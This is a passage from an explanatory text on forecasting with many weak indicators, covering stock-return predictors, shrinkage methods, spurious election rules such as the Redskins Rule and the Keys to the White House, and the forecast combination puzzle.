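In the December 2025 version, published predictors kept 56% of their original return in the later years and the mined ratios kept about 50%, according to *The Emperor Has No Alpha*, a summary by the quantitative trader Samir Varma. The gap was only two percentage points in earlier versions. Adjusting for how far each portfolio moves with the whole market changes the figures to 60% and 52%. With a further adjustment for three other well-known patterns in returns, the mined ratios kept more of their return than the published predictors. All these differences are within the margin of error. Although peer review takes about five years on average in this field, it seems to have added little or nothing to a computer search that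 can be run in an afternoon.

The comparison could be unfair if the mined ratios had stronger records to begin with. Chen and colleagues repeated it using only ratios whose t-statistic was within 10% of the published predictor's and whose average return was within 30% of the published predictor's, and got similar results. They also examined three of the most famous predictors individually. The table gives returns in percent per month after the original years.

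| Predictor | Published version | Matched ratios |
|---|---|---|
| Book-to-market (a company's accounting value relative to its market value) | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Momentum (the stock's own return over the past year) | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| Size (the company's market value) | 0.15 | 0.42 |

The search also found many of the same ideas as the academics. Using only returns from 1963 to 1980, Chen and colleagues listed the 20 accounting items with the highest t-statistics. All 20 fit themes in the academic literature, most of which economists published years or decades after 1980. For example, companies whose assets grew quickly went on to have low returns. A portfolio that bet against them earned an average of 0.86% a month in 1963–1980 and slightly more in 1981–2004. A prominent paper on the subject did not appear until 2004. From 2005, the portfolio earned about a third of its 1963–1980 return. On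 average, returns from the other items on the list also held up through 2004 and were much lower afterwards.

These returns are before trading costs. They are also weaker in portfolios that weight stocks by company size. When the researchers re-ranked the ratios every June by their performance over the past 30 years, the lowest-ranked fifth lost 17% of its predictive return in the following year when stocks were weighted equally and 57% when they were weighted by company size. Much of the predictability is therefore in small stocks, which are expensive to trade.

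### Ticker symbols and the choice of data

The search used no theory about any particular ratio, but the data had in effect already passed an admission rule. Accountants designed these quantities to describe how companies are doing, and investors have used them to pick stocks since at least the 1930s.

Chen and colleagues tested how much this mattered by mining data that should contain no information. They grouped stocks by the first, second and third letters of their ticker symbols, the short codes that identify them on an exchange. This gave 80 groups and 3,160 pairs, each a possible portfolio that buys one group and sells the other. The portfolios that passed the same cut-off of 2 had later returns of about zero.

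About 6,000 of the 29,315 ratios passed the cut-off. If all of them had been useless, about 1,300 would have passed by luck, so most of those that passed probably reflected a real pattern, at least during the original years. Among the ticker pairs, about 140 would pass by luck alone.

From these figures, we estimate that adding 140 absurd indicators (the lucky ticker portfolios) to 6,000 sensible ones (the ratios) and averaging them all would reduce the share of the return that survives from 50% to about 49%. Chen and colleagues conclude that only what is mined matters, not the amount of mining. That is right for an average over everything above a fixed cut-off, as long as the mixture of good and bad candidates stays the same. It would be wrong for a forecaster who had mostly ticker letters to choose from, because nearly every candidate that passed the cut-off would have done so by luck.

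So requiring only that the data have something to do with companies helped a great deal here, and having a specific explanation for each indicator added little.

### Risk, mispricing and no explanation

Some kinds of explanation may be better than others. Chen and colleagues read the original papers and sorted the 173 predictors by the reason each paper gave. They classed 34 as risk, 105 as mispricing and 34 as agnostic, meaning that the paper took no side or offered no explanation. The paper that introduced company size as a predictor, for instance, concluded that it was not at all clear why the effect existed.

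The predictors with a risk explanation lost 66% of their return, compared with 43% for the rest, although in theory they should have lasted best. The gap of 23 percentage points has a standard error of about 15, so it may be due to chance, but there is no sign that these predictors were more stable. Mathematical rigour did not help either. Only 24 predictors had a formal model behind them, and the six with the most elaborate models, fitted to match measured features of the economy, did worst on average. One of these models explained why companies that own a lot of real estate should earn higher returns, but the predictor returned only 0.08% a month from 2005 to 2023.

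Versions of the paper up to March 2025 concluded that predictors with risk explanations or formal models did worse than others, and suggested that peer review had mislabelled mispricing as risk. The December 2025 conclusion, quoted by the blogger himaginary (2026), is milder about performance, but the change seems to be mostly one of emphasis. The new conclusion describes most types of research, including work based on risk or formal models, as very similar to the mined ratios, and says that the study cannot identify the economic mechanism behind the result. It still holds that mispricing is the main source of predictability, and Varma reports that the risk-based predictors still trail the mined ratios on most measures in the new version.

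The December version also gives more attention to the agnostic predictors, which kept 9 to 31 percentage points more of their return, depending on the measure. Varma infers that less theory means better results, but size, the best-known agnostic predictor, did badly. The difference more likely comes from the data, because many agnostic predictors use a stock's past returns, which the accounting ratios do not contain.

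### Predicting the whole market

Besides predicting which stocks will do better than others, economists have looked for indicators of the equity premium, the return of the whole stock market minus the return on safe short-term government debt. In *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, published in final form in 2008, Goyal and Welch examined the standard candidates, including dividends relative to share prices, interest rates, and a ratio derived from a theory of how households plan their consumption. Earlier papers had usually shown that their variable fitted past returns, but Goyal and Welch asked whether an investor could have used it at the time.

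A common measure for such a test is the out-of-sample R²:

R² = 1 − Σₜ (rₜ − fₜ)² / Σₜ (rₜ − mₜ)²

Here rₜ is the actual premium in month t, fₜ is the forecast, and mₜ is the average premium over all earlier months. A positive value means the forecast was more accurate than the historical average. In an early version of their study, Goyal and Welch found that none of the variables would have helped an investor do better than the historical average.

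Economists kept proposing new variables. Goyal, Welch and Zafirov tested 29 of them from 26 later papers, along with the original 17, on data up to the end of 2021 (*A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, 2024). More than a third of the new variables no longer had a significant relation with the premium, even over the full period, which included the years in which their discoverers had found one. Half of the others predicted poorly out of sample, but a small number still did reasonably well. Welch, Goyal and Zafirov also recommend fitting each indicator separately to the two halves of the record (*A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II*, a web page about the study). If an indicator's weight differs greatly between the halves or changes sign, the forecaster has little reason to trust it.

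One reason accounting ratios survived when these variables did not is that there is only one market return a month. An indicator that really explains 0.5% of the variance in monthly market returns would be useful to an investor, but its correlation with returns is only about 0.07. The expected t-statistic is roughly that correlation times the square root of the number of months, so it takes 800 months, or 67 years, to reach 2. By then the economy may have changed so much that the early data are of little use.

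Thousands of stocks give much clearer evidence each month, because a portfolio that buys some stocks and sells others cancels out most movements of the whole market and partly averages out the luck of individual companies. If single stocks had a standard deviation of 12% a month and moved independently, the standard deviation of a portfolio with 200 stocks on each side would be only 1.2%. Stocks with similar accounts tend to move together, however, and Chen and colleagues give 3.5% a month as the typical standard deviation for these portfolios. Portfolios based on the published predictors earned an average of 0.72% a month in the years originally studied. With that return and standard deviation, the expected t-statistic reaches 2 after about eight years of data.

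After the original years, the average fell to 0.37% a month, which would take about 30 years to distinguish from zero. A forecaster can therefore detect a good stock predictor fairly quickly, but may need decades to learn that it has become half as good. Flu forecasters, by contrast, could correct a weight within weeks.

### Luck, publication and faster trading

Returns from a predictor may fall after publication because its early success was partly luck, or because traders read about it and act on it. If it identifies stocks that are too cheap, traders buy them, which raises the price and removes the opportunity. By contrast, web searches became less accurate predictors because Google changed its search engine.

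McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, separated these causes by their timing. They studied 97 published predictors and divided each one's record into three periods: the years the original paper studied, the years between the end of its data and its publication, and the years after publication. Returns due to luck should disappear once the original data end, whereas most traders would learn about the predictor only from the publication.

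According to a summary by the CFA Institute (2016), an association of investment professionals, returns were 26% lower between the end of the original data and publication than in that data, and 58% lower after publication. A predictor that had earned 1% a month would earn 0.74% and then 0.42%. McLean and Pontiff attribute the further fall of 32 percentage points to traders who had learned from the research. The 26% is an upper bound on the effect of luck and selection, because some traders may have seen early drafts.

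Older data offer another way to measure luck, since nobody in 1930 could trade on a paper from 1990. Juhani Linnainmaa, a finance professor, collected records back to 1918 and tested modern trading rules on them. In the Tuck School of Business' *Finance Questions, Answered*, he estimates that about half of the published rules are false. His estimate allows for a larger effect of luck than McLean and Pontiff's, though a rule could also fail on old data because markets worked differently before the Second World War.

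Publication also does not easily explain the later decline. Most of the ratios that Chen and colleagues mined had never appeared in a journal, yet they lost about as much of their return as the published ones. Some of them resemble published predictors, and traders who act on a published predictor will also affect the returns of ratios similar to it. But ratios with strong early records and little in common with any published predictor also did about as well as the published ones.

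Calendar time may explain the decline better. Fast internet was widely available by about 2004 and made information and trading cheaper for everyone. When Chen and colleagues allowed for a general drop in returns after that year, the end of a paper's original data made almost no further difference. For predictors without a risk explanation, the estimated loss at that point shrank from 43% to about 3%. This doesn't prove that the internet was responsible, because monthly returns are too noisy to date the decline of any one predictor. Over five years, the standard error of a portfolio's average monthly return is about 0.45 percentage points, which is more than many of these portfolios earn in a month.

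A forecaster can use the pattern without knowing its cause. Stock predictors have on average kept about half of their measured return, so it would be sensible to halve a predictor's weight from the start. However, individual predictors vary around that average, and the more recent record is worse.

### How ridge and lasso weight many weak signals

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that testing each predictor alone is a limitation, since an investor would combine many and need to know how much each adds to the others. The mined portfolios contain many distinct signals, with more than 80% of pairwise correlations below 0.25 in absolute value. But ordinary regression handles a large number of weak indicators badly, so forecasters usually apply shrinkage.

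Ridge regression, which penalises the squares of the weights, picks the weights bᵢ that minimise

Σₜ (yₜ − Σᵢ bᵢ·xᵢₜ)² + λ·Σᵢ bᵢ²

where yₜ is the return in month t, xᵢₜ is the value of indicator i known beforehand, and λ is the strength of the penalty. If X is the table of indicators, with a row for each month and a column for each indicator, the solution is

b = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy

where I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. With a single indicator, this becomes b = Σxy / (Σx² + λ). Suppose there are 240 months of data, standardised so that Σx² = 240, and Σxy = 24. Without a penalty the weight is 24/240 = 0.10. With λ = 240 it is 24/480 = 0.05.

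Lasso, which ARGO used for flu, penalises the absolute values of the weights instead. If we minimise half the squared error plus λ·|b|, the weight for a single indicator is (|Σxy| − λ)/Σx² with the sign of Σxy, or zero if λ is larger than |Σxy|. The table shows both methods applied to three unpenalised weights, each for an indicator on its own.

| Without a penalty | Ridge, λ = 240 | Lasso, λ = 12 |
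|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.04 | 0.02 | 0 |

Ridge cuts every weight by the same proportion, while lasso subtracts a fixed amount from each and drops the weakest indicator. Lasso tends to work better when a few indicators matter and the rest are useless, which is probably why it did so well with flu searches. Ridge is better suited to very many indicators that each contribute a little.

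If 100 unrelated indicators each have a true weight of 0.02 or −0.02, together they explain 4% of the variance in returns. With 240 months of data, the standard error of each weight is about 0.065, so a forecaster can't tell which indicators work. If she estimates the weights one by one and uses them without a penalty, her average squared error will be about 38% larger than if she had ignored all the indicators. With the best ridge penalty, which here is about 2,500 and cuts each weight by more than 90%, her error will be about 0.35% smaller than if she had ignored them. The record is too short for her to capture most of the available 4%.

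### Very large return models

Some financial economists use far more weights than they have outcomes. Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2024) argue for this in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*. They started with 15 standard indicators of the market's return, most from Goyal and Welch's collection, and turned them into as many as 12,000 new ones. Each new indicator is the sine or cosine of a randomly weighted sum of the original 15. They then used ridge regression to set the weights on the new indicators, in some cases from only the previous 12 months of returns.

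Kelly and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions and with suitable shrinkage, larger models should do better out of sample, even though using so many weights looks like extreme overfitting. As the number of weights approaches the number of months, an unpenalised model forecasts terribly because it can match every past return only by using extreme positive and negative weights. Once there are more weights than months, many sets of weights match the past perfectly. Ridge favours the sets with small weights, and adding indicators allows each weight to be smaller by spreading the fit over more of them. A large model can also approximate a complicated relation that a small model would miss.

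Their backtests on the US market agreed with the theory. They judged the forecasts by the risk-adjusted profits of an investor who bought more when the forecast was higher, and these profits improved as the number of weights grew. Such an investor can make money even when the out-of-sample R² is negative, because forecasts that are much too large may still have the right sign.

Stefan Nagel objects in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction* (2025) that the model had learned almost nothing from the indicators. His argument begins with another way of writing the ridge forecast. For a new month with indicator values x, the forecast is

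xᵀb = xᵀXᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹y

The terms in front of y reduce to one weight for each past month, so the forecast is a weighted sum of past returns, however many indicators the model has. With a 12-month window, the sum includes only 12 returns. Months whose indicators were most like today's get the most weight. These are usually the most recent months, because dividends, interest rates and similar quantities change slowly. Trading on the forecasts therefore tends to mean buying after the market has risen, which is a simple momentum strategy. It also means taking smaller positions when the indicators have been volatile, because then no past month closely resembles the present.

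A momentum strategy of this kind happened to be profitable in the historical US data. To check whether the model had learned this from the data, Nagel ran it on artificial returns in which losses tended to follow gains. A model that could learn from 12 months of data should have switched to betting against recent returns. Nagel's model still followed momentum and did badly.

Nagel's objection is convincing for short windows, where an ordinary out-of-sample test made the model's built-in behavior look like something learned from the data. It does not refute the theorem that a model with more weights than outcomes can forecast well if shrinkage is strong enough, and it is weaker for longer windows, where similar months need not be recent. But the 12,000 indicators contain no information beyond the original 15, and a forecaster with only 12 returns to learn from cannot get much more out of those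 15 by deriving thousands of indicators from them.

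## US presidential elections: many possible indicators and about twenty outcomes

Forecasters get a new stock market return every month, but a new presidential election result only every four years. Regular opinion polls began in the 1930s, and many models use economic data that start at about the same time or later, so a forecaster usually has about twenty elections to learn from. There is no limit to the number of indicators a forecaster can compare with those results.

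### The Redskins Rule

On 30 October 2000, the sports statistician Steve Hirdt was preparing for a television broadcast of a football game between the Tennessee Titans and the Washington Redskins (now the Washington Commanders). It was Washington's last home game before the election, and he wanted an election-related fact for the commentators. In ESPN's *'Redskins Rule'*, Hirdt recalls listing the team's last home game before each election and trying to match the results to Democratic and Republican victories. He then looked at the incumbent party and found that, in all 15 elections from 1940 to 1996, it kept the White House if the team had won and lost it if the team had lost.

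Washington lost that night, and the incumbent party's candidate, Al Gore, lost the election. In 2004 the team lost again, but President George W. Bush won re-election. Hirdt then revised the rule, arguing that because Gore had won the popular vote in 2000, the meaning of the next game was reversed. He told the Los Angeles Times (*Will the 'Redskins Rule' dictate fate of McCain, Obama?*, 2008) that a home win favours the party that won the popular vote at the previous election. The Washington Times (2008) put the rule's accuracy at 94% or 100%, depending on how people applied it.

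| Election | Last home game | Original rule | Revised rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Lost | Right | Right (in hindsight) |
| 2004 | Lost | Wrong | Right (in hindsight) |
| 2008 | Lost | Right | Right |
| 2012 | Lost | Wrong | Wrong |
| 2016 | Won | Wrong | Wrong |
| 2020 | Won | Wrong | Right |
| 2024 | Won | Wrong | Wrong |

The original rule has been right in two of the seven elections since Hirdt noticed it, and the revised rule in two of the five since he revised it. Before the 2024 election, the Washington television station WUSA9 reported a third version, in which the rule had "flipped" in 2004 and a home win now favoured the challenging party. That version correctly predicted Donald Trump's win, but it is wrong for 2008.

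The perfect early record also depends on leaving out 1932. The team, which played in Boston until 1937, won its last home game before that year's election, but President Herbert Hoover lost.

### How many coin tosses match sixteen elections

A fair coin matches 16 election results with probability 1/2¹⁶, or one in 65,536. Among 65,536 such coins, there will be one perfect match on average, and the chance of at least one is about 63%. These figures assume that the tosses are independent across elections and across coins.

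The number is probably lower for football games. From 1940 to 1996, the team won nine of its 15 games and the incumbent party won nine of the 15 elections. If each wins 60% of the time, they agree by chance in 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of elections, and about 18,000 candidates are enough to expect one perfect match. The number is lower still if people would also report a rule that was always wrong, since they could reverse it.

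Although Hirdt did not try thousands of rules himself, many other people look for coincidences like this, and the public hears only about the ones that work. A hundred sports teams, ten ways of picking a game, eight statistics from each game and four ways of describing an election result make 32,000 possible rules. Many of these rules overlap, so perfect matches come in clusters. This lowers the chance of finding at least one but doesn't change the expected number.

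A forecaster could have admitted the Redskins Rule safely if she had allowed for the size of this search. Suppose she gave a probability of one in a million to the rule being right 95% of the time, and the rest to it being no better than a coin toss. By Bayes' theorem, the 15 matches up to 1996 would raise that one-in-a-million probability to 1.5%, and the match in 2000 would raise it to 2.8%. In 2004, the rule would have moved a fifty-fifty forecast against Bush by little more than one percentage point. After the later misses, the probability would fall below one in a million.

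If she had started at 0.1%, which might seem sceptical enough for a football game, she would have reached 97% by 2004 and given Bush less than a 7% chance. Starting at 0.1% makes sense for an indicator that someone named before looking at the results, but it is far too high for the best of many thousands.

### The largest correlation among useless indicators

The same problem affects indicators that take many values, such as growth in income. If an indicator has no real relation to the outcome, its correlation r over n elections will still differ from zero by chance. The quantity arctanh(r) then approximately follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√(n − 3). Among N useless indicators, the largest chance correlation, ignoring its sign, is therefore roughly

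r = tanh(z/√(n − 3))

where z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds in size with probability 1/N. For 1,000 indicators, z is 3.29. With 20 elections, √(n − 3) is 4.12, so r is tanh(0.80), or about 0.66. An indicator with that correlation appears to explain 44% of the variation in election results.

| Useless indicators tried | 20 outcomes | 100 outcomes | 500 outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
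| 10 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 | 0.66 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.17 |

The calculation assumes that the data are roughly normal, the indicators are independent of each other, and the outcomes are independent over time. Overlap among the indicators makes the largest correlation smaller, because there are fewer separate chances for a high one. Trends can make it larger, because two quantities that both rise for decades will correlate strongly even if they are unrelated.

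Useful indicators are hard to pick out among so many. An indicator with a true correlation of 0.5 would be valuable to an election forecaster, but over 20 elections it has only about a 15% chance of showing a correlation above 0.66. If she ranks it against 1,000 useless indicators by past performance, a useless one will usually come first. This would be much less of a problem with data from a hundred elections, but collecting that data would take 400 years.

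### The Keys to the White House

Forecasters can give every indicator the same weight to avoid estimating weights from so few elections. The historian Allan Lichtman and the geophysicist Vladimir Keilis-Borok did this in 1981, adapting methods that Keilis-Borok had developed for predicting earthquakes. They looked for conditions that had separated the incumbent party's victories from its defeats in the 31 elections from 1860 to 1980.

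Their system, the Keys to the White House, now has 13 true-or-false statements, or keys, and "true" always favours the incumbent party. The keys cover the party's gains in the House of Representatives, the contest for its nomination, whether the sitting president is running, third parties, the economy in the short and long term, policy change, social unrest, scandal, foreign failure, foreign success, and the charisma of each candidate. If six or more are false, the system predicts that the incumbent party will lose. All keys have equal weight, even the nomination contest, which Lichtman considers the best single predictor.

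Equal weights keep the model from relying heavily on a key that matched past elections by luck, but the choice of keys can still overfit. Lichtman and Keilis-Borok dropped some keys from their early versions and added others. The statistician Nate Silver compared Lichtman to a locksmith who can keep making new keys until he has opened every door. Lichtman replies that the keys come from the theory that voters judge how well the incumbent party has governed, not from random data mining.

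Equal weights can also count one event several times. Critics have asked why only two keys concern the economy. Lichtman answers that a bad economy can turn other keys too, as when the Great Depression also caused social unrest, heavy losses in the House and a charismatic challenger. A regression would estimate what each of these keys adds after accounting for the economy, whereas the checklist gives each one full weight.

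Some keys require judgement, which makes the record harder to interpret. In 2016, Lichtman predicted a Trump victory with six false keys and one undecided. He marked the third-party key false because he expected the Libertarian candidate to win more than 5% of the vote, but the candidate got 3.3%. In his 2024 book, he changed that key to true and the undecided key, on the nomination contest, to false, so the total was still six. If he had called the third-party key correctly before the election, he would have had five false keys and one undecided, which gives no clear prediction.

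Lichtman has made predictions for 11 elections since 1984. In 2000 he chose Gore, who won the popular vote but lost the election, and in 2016 he chose Trump, who won the election but lost the popular vote. In 2024 he chose Kamala Harris, who lost both. Judged consistently by either the presidency or the popular vote, he was right nine times out of 11. Polls are a better comparison than a coin, which would do as well about 3% of the time. The bloggers Emerson and Lovito noted that whoever led the polls had won nine of the ten elections up to 2020. Lichtman reasonably objects that he often makes his prediction long before the final polls. He predicted Barack Obama's re-election in March 2010, when Obama's approval rating was 48%.

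The number of false keys is also a poor guide to the margin. Four keys were false in 1880, 1924, 1972 and 2004, when the incumbent party won by 0.09, 25.2, 23.2 and 2.5 percentage points. Lichtman compares this criticism to faulting a pregnancy test for not giving the date of conception. That is a fair defence, since the Keys are meant to predict only the winner, but margins contain much of the evidence about whether an indicator works. Gelman, Hullman and colleagues argue in *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts* (2020) that landslides such as 1972 are easy to call, so they provide almost no evidence about a model that predicts only winners. Elections as close as 2000 are practically coin tosses, so a model deserves little credit for getting them right. By contrast, every election can provide some evidence about a model that predicts the vote share.

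### The Economist's 2020 model

The Economist published a forecast of this kind for the 2020 election. *An Updated Dynamic Bayesian Forecasting Model for the 2020 Election* (Heidemanns, Gelman and Morris, 2020) describes how the forecast combined economic and political conditions with polls.

The national part of the model uses the 18 elections from 1948 to 2016. Morris (2020), in *Innovations in poll aggregation and election forecasting*, lists its indicators:

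- an index of economic growth that combines eight variables
- the president's approval rating
- political polarisation, measured by the share of swing voters
- whether the sitting president is running

The index combines eight overlapping economic variables, so the model doesn't have to estimate a separate weight for each. The effect of growth can vary with polarisation and with whether the president is running. Morris estimated the weights with elastic net, a form of shrinkage that combines the ridge and lasso penalties.

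The model then turns the national forecast into a starting estimate for each state and updates it with polls, which get more weight as the election approaches. For example, suppose the forecast and the polls have independent errors, and each gets a weight proportional to one divided by its squared typical error. If the economic and political forecast has a typical error of 2.6 points and polls taken months ahead have a typical error of 5 points, the polls get 21% of the weight. If the polls' typical error falls to 1.5 points near election day, they get 75%.

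### Leave-one-out testing

With 18 elections, setting aside five or six for an out-of-sample test would leave very few for estimating the weights. Morris used leave-one-out testing instead. He removed one election, estimated the weights from the other 17, and forecast the missing result. Repeating this for every election gives 18 errors, which he summarised as

√( (1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − fᵢ)² )

where yᵢ is the Democratic share of the two-party vote in election i, and fᵢ is the forecast made without that election. The result was 2.6 percentage points. If the forecaster had instead predicted each election from the average of the other 17, the figure would have been about 5.8 points, so the indicators cut the typical error by more than half.

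The 2.6-point figure is probably too optimistic for a new election. Morris and his colleagues knew all 18 results when they chose the indicators, so their choice could still reflect an election that was left out when calculating the weights. The Redskins Rule shows how badly this kind of test can mislead. The rule fits all 16 elections from 1940 to 2000, so whichever one is left out, it still fits the other 15 perfectly and predicts the missing one correctly.

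To catch this, the forecaster has to repeat the search for indicators each time she leaves out an election. Suppose she starts with 65,536 coins. On average, two of them will match the other 15 elections, and each has an even chance of matching the one left out. Over all 16 elections, she would then get about eight right instead of the apparent 16. A computer can easily repeat the search over a fixed list, but a person who already knows which stories fit the past will find it hard.

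### What one more election can show

Even an honest test on 18 elections leaves much of a model to judgement. Heidemanns and colleagues acknowledge that their forecast is sensitive to the indicators they chose, their starting assumptions and the assumed correlations between states. At one point, the model gave Joe Biden a 99% chance of winning the popular vote. Gelman and colleagues thought this was too high, looked for the reason, and found bugs in the code and other things to improve. The revised figure was 98%. No election result had contradicted the 99%, and the earlier model had already been tested on the 2008, 2012 and 2016 elections.

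On 1 September 2020, the model forecast 54% of the two-party vote for Biden and an 87% chance that he would win the presidency. He won with about 52.3%. An error of 1.7 points is respectable two months before an election, but it is little evidence of whether 87% was the right probability. Gelman and colleagues calculate that even with ten independent events, each forecast at 70%, anywhere from five to nine of them happening would be consistent with good calibration.

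State results add less information than their number suggests, because polls and models tend to err in the same direction across the country. If the errors in any two states had a correlation of 0.5, for example, we would learn about as much about a model's average error from 50 states as from two independent ones. The 500 state results from ten elections would then be equivalent to about 20 independent observations.

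The 2024 election was another test of models that combine polls with other data. *A Dynamic Forecast* (Lindsay and Allen, 2024) used polls and the previous election's result, and put more weight on polls as the election approached. On 1 September, its model gave Harris a 57% chance of winning and forecast 289 electoral votes for her, but she won 226.

The model and the Keys both favoured Harris, who lost, but the model's forecast was much less confident. Its Brier score was 0.32, slightly worse than the 0.25 for a fifty-fifty forecast. The Keys give no probability, but a forecaster who based one on their earlier record of nine out of ten would have given Harris 90% and scored 0.81. The model's probability of a Trump victory was about four times the probability under that reading of the Keys, which is modest evidence in the model's favour. Had Harris won, the model would have scored 0.18 and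 the Keys 0.01.

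## Economic and epidemic forecasts: weights from past accuracy against equal weights

A forecaster with several forecasts of the same outcome can treat each as an indicator and weight it by its past accuracy. Economists have studied how to do this since the 1960s, and epidemiologists have more recently tried it with flu and COVID-19 forecasts. The usual benchmark is a plain mean, which gives every forecast equal weight regardless of its record.

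The plain mean is surprisingly hard to beat. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reports that it was more accurate than the individual forecasting methods in a competition on 1,001 data series, published in 1982. In the more recent M4 competition, an equal-weight combination came third for yearly data, and a median of four simple models came sixth for point forecasts, which are single numbers without a range. Clemen (1989) reviewed the early research in *Combining forecasts* and asked why the plain mean worked so well. Economists later named this the forecast combination puzzle. It is puzzling because a forecaster who knew how accurate each forecast was could always do at least as well as the plain mean by using that knowledge.

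### The best weights for two forecasts

J. M. Bates and Clive Granger worked out the best weights for two forecasts in 1969. They assumed that both forecasts are unbiased, meaning that their errors average zero. Let s₁ and s₂ be the standard deviations of the two errors and r the correlation between them. If the first forecast gets weight w₁ and the other gets 1 − w₁, the error of the combination has variance

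V = w₁²·s₁² + (1 − w₁)²·s₂² + 2w₁(1 − w₁)·r·s₁·s₂

Plotted against w₁, this is a U-shaped curve. Its lowest point is where the slope is zero:

2w₁·s₁² − 2(1 − w₁)·s₂² + 2(1 − 2w₁)·r·s₁·s₂ = 0

Collecting the terms in w₁ gives

w₁ = (s₂² − r·s₁·s₂) / (s₁² + s₂² − 2r·s₁·s₂)

Suppose the two forecasts' errors have standard deviations of 1 and 1.2 and a correlation of 0.5. The numerator is 1.44 − 0.6 = 0.84 and the denominator is 1 + 1.44 − 1.2 = 1.24, so w₁ is about 0.68. The error variance is 1 for the better forecast alone, 0.91 for equal weights and 0.87 for the best weights. Equal weights achieve about 70% of the possible reduction in variance, and the best weights lower it by only about another 4%.

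The formula also gives the worse forecast a negative weight when the correlation is above s₁/s₂, here 0.83. At a correlation of 0.9, the weights are 1.29 and −0.29. Subtracting the worse forecast cancels some of the error that the two share, as in the example of the waste heat near the thermometer. But few forecasters would want to rely on a negative weight estimated from a short record.

### What it costs to estimate a weight

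In practice the forecaster has to estimate the error sizes and the correlation from past errors, so she will miss the best weight. In the example, missing it by d raises the error variance by 1.24·d². Equal weights miss it by 0.18, which raises the variance by 0.04. Estimated weights will beat equal weights only if they typically miss by less than 0.18.

Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts*, give a rule for when this happens. With m forecasts and T past outcomes, estimating the weights by regression raises the expected error variance by a fraction (m − 1)/T, even under conditions that favour the regression. Estimated weights do better than equal weights if the best weights improve on equal weights by more than this fraction. In the example the improvement is 0.039/0.871, or 4.5%, and m − 1 is 1, so the forecaster needs about 22 past outcomes for estimated weights to match equal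 weights.

| Past outcomes | Error variance with an estimated weight | Error variance with equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| 22 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 50 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Unlimited | 0.87 | 0.91 |

A forecaster with data from twenty elections would thus do slightly better to weight these two forecasts equally than to estimate a single weight from the data. With ten forecasts and the same 4.5% advantage, she would need about 200 outcomes for estimated weights to do as well as equal weights.

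The forecaster can lose less accuracy to estimation error by estimating fewer quantities. Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, support a common recommendation to ignore the correlation and weight each forecast in proportion to one divided by its squared error size. In the example this gives w₁ = 1.44/2.44 = 0.59 instead of 0.68. If the error sizes were known exactly, the error variance would be 0.88, which keeps about three quarters of the advantage that the 0.68 weight has over equal weights. The estimated weight also varies only about half as much from sample to sample, assuming roughly normal errors, and the forecaster matches the accuracy of equal weights after seven or eight outcomes rather than 22.

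### Competing explanations of the puzzle

Smith and Wallis attribute the whole puzzle to this error in estimating the weights. They support the explanation with a simulation and a reanalysis of an earlier study of economic forecasts.

In *The forecast combination puzzle*, Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues give the argument a more general theory. They object that forecasters derive the best weights as if the weights were fixed numbers, and only afterwards estimate them from noisy data. Estimating the weights usually increases the variance of the combination, and can also bias it even if every forecast is unbiased. The bias arises because the same data often shape both the forecasts and the weights. When two forecasts are combined, for example, and one tends to get a larger weight when it is higher than the other, the combination will be too high on average. The combination with "optimal" weights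 may then do worse than equal weights, or even than one of the original forecasts.

Estimation error can explain the puzzle only if the best weights improve little on equal ones. Elliott and Liao checked this on forecasts of US economic growth from 1968 to 2019, using 6,648 groups of three professional forecasters who had predicted more than 40 of the same quarters. On new data, the plain mean beat the estimated weights in about half of the groups. The groups overlap, so they provide much less evidence than 6,648 separate tests would. But the forecasters' errors were similar in size and positively correlated in every pair, conditions under which the best weights differ little from equal ones.

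The gains can be large if some forecasters are much better than the rest, or if their errors tend to cancel out. Elliott and Liao find that, with errors like those in the survey, the best approach in the cases least favourable to a plain mean of all the forecasts is to drop some forecasts and average the others equally. This approach uses the record to decide which forecasts to admit, but not to set their exact weights.

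Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023), in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, instead attribute much of the puzzle to the tests researchers use to compare combinations. In one simulation, the best weight on the first forecast was 0.25, and they tested whether the estimated best weights were more accurate than equal weights. At every sample size below 1,000, the test detected the difference less than half the time. Many studies that found no significant advantage over equal weights may therefore have missed a real one.

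As a remedy, Frazier and colleagues also propose fitting the models and the weights together in one step. Forecasters normally fit each model to the data first, and then choose weights for the finished forecasts. The one-step combination should beat equal weights in all but trivial cases. This is useful for someone who builds all the models herself, but not for someone who receives finished forecasts from thirty research teams and can't refit their models. And an advantage that a test can't detect in several hundred outcomes will often be too small to matter to her.

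Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2015), in *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, accept that estimation error matters but argue that the reputation of equal weights is inflated. Researchers usually remove poor forecasts before they compare ways of combining the rest, and they have less reason to emphasise the plain mean when it does badly. Equal weights can do very badly when the pool contains a useless forecast. Suppose an indicator explains half of the variation in an outcome. One forecast uses it correctly, and the other always predicts the average outcome. With plenty of data, the mean of the two forecasts has a squared error 25% larger than that of the first forecast.

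Qian and colleagues therefore distinguish between matching the best forecast in the pool, without knowing which it is, and finding a combination that beats all of them. The added error from pursuing the first aim grows only with the logarithm of the number of forecasts, so a forecaster can admit many candidates with little loss of accuracy. For the second aim, the added error grows much faster when the record is long relative to the number of forecasts. They suggest including the plain mean as a candidate, so that the forecaster can fall back on it if the estimated weights do poorly.

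### Equal weights for indicators

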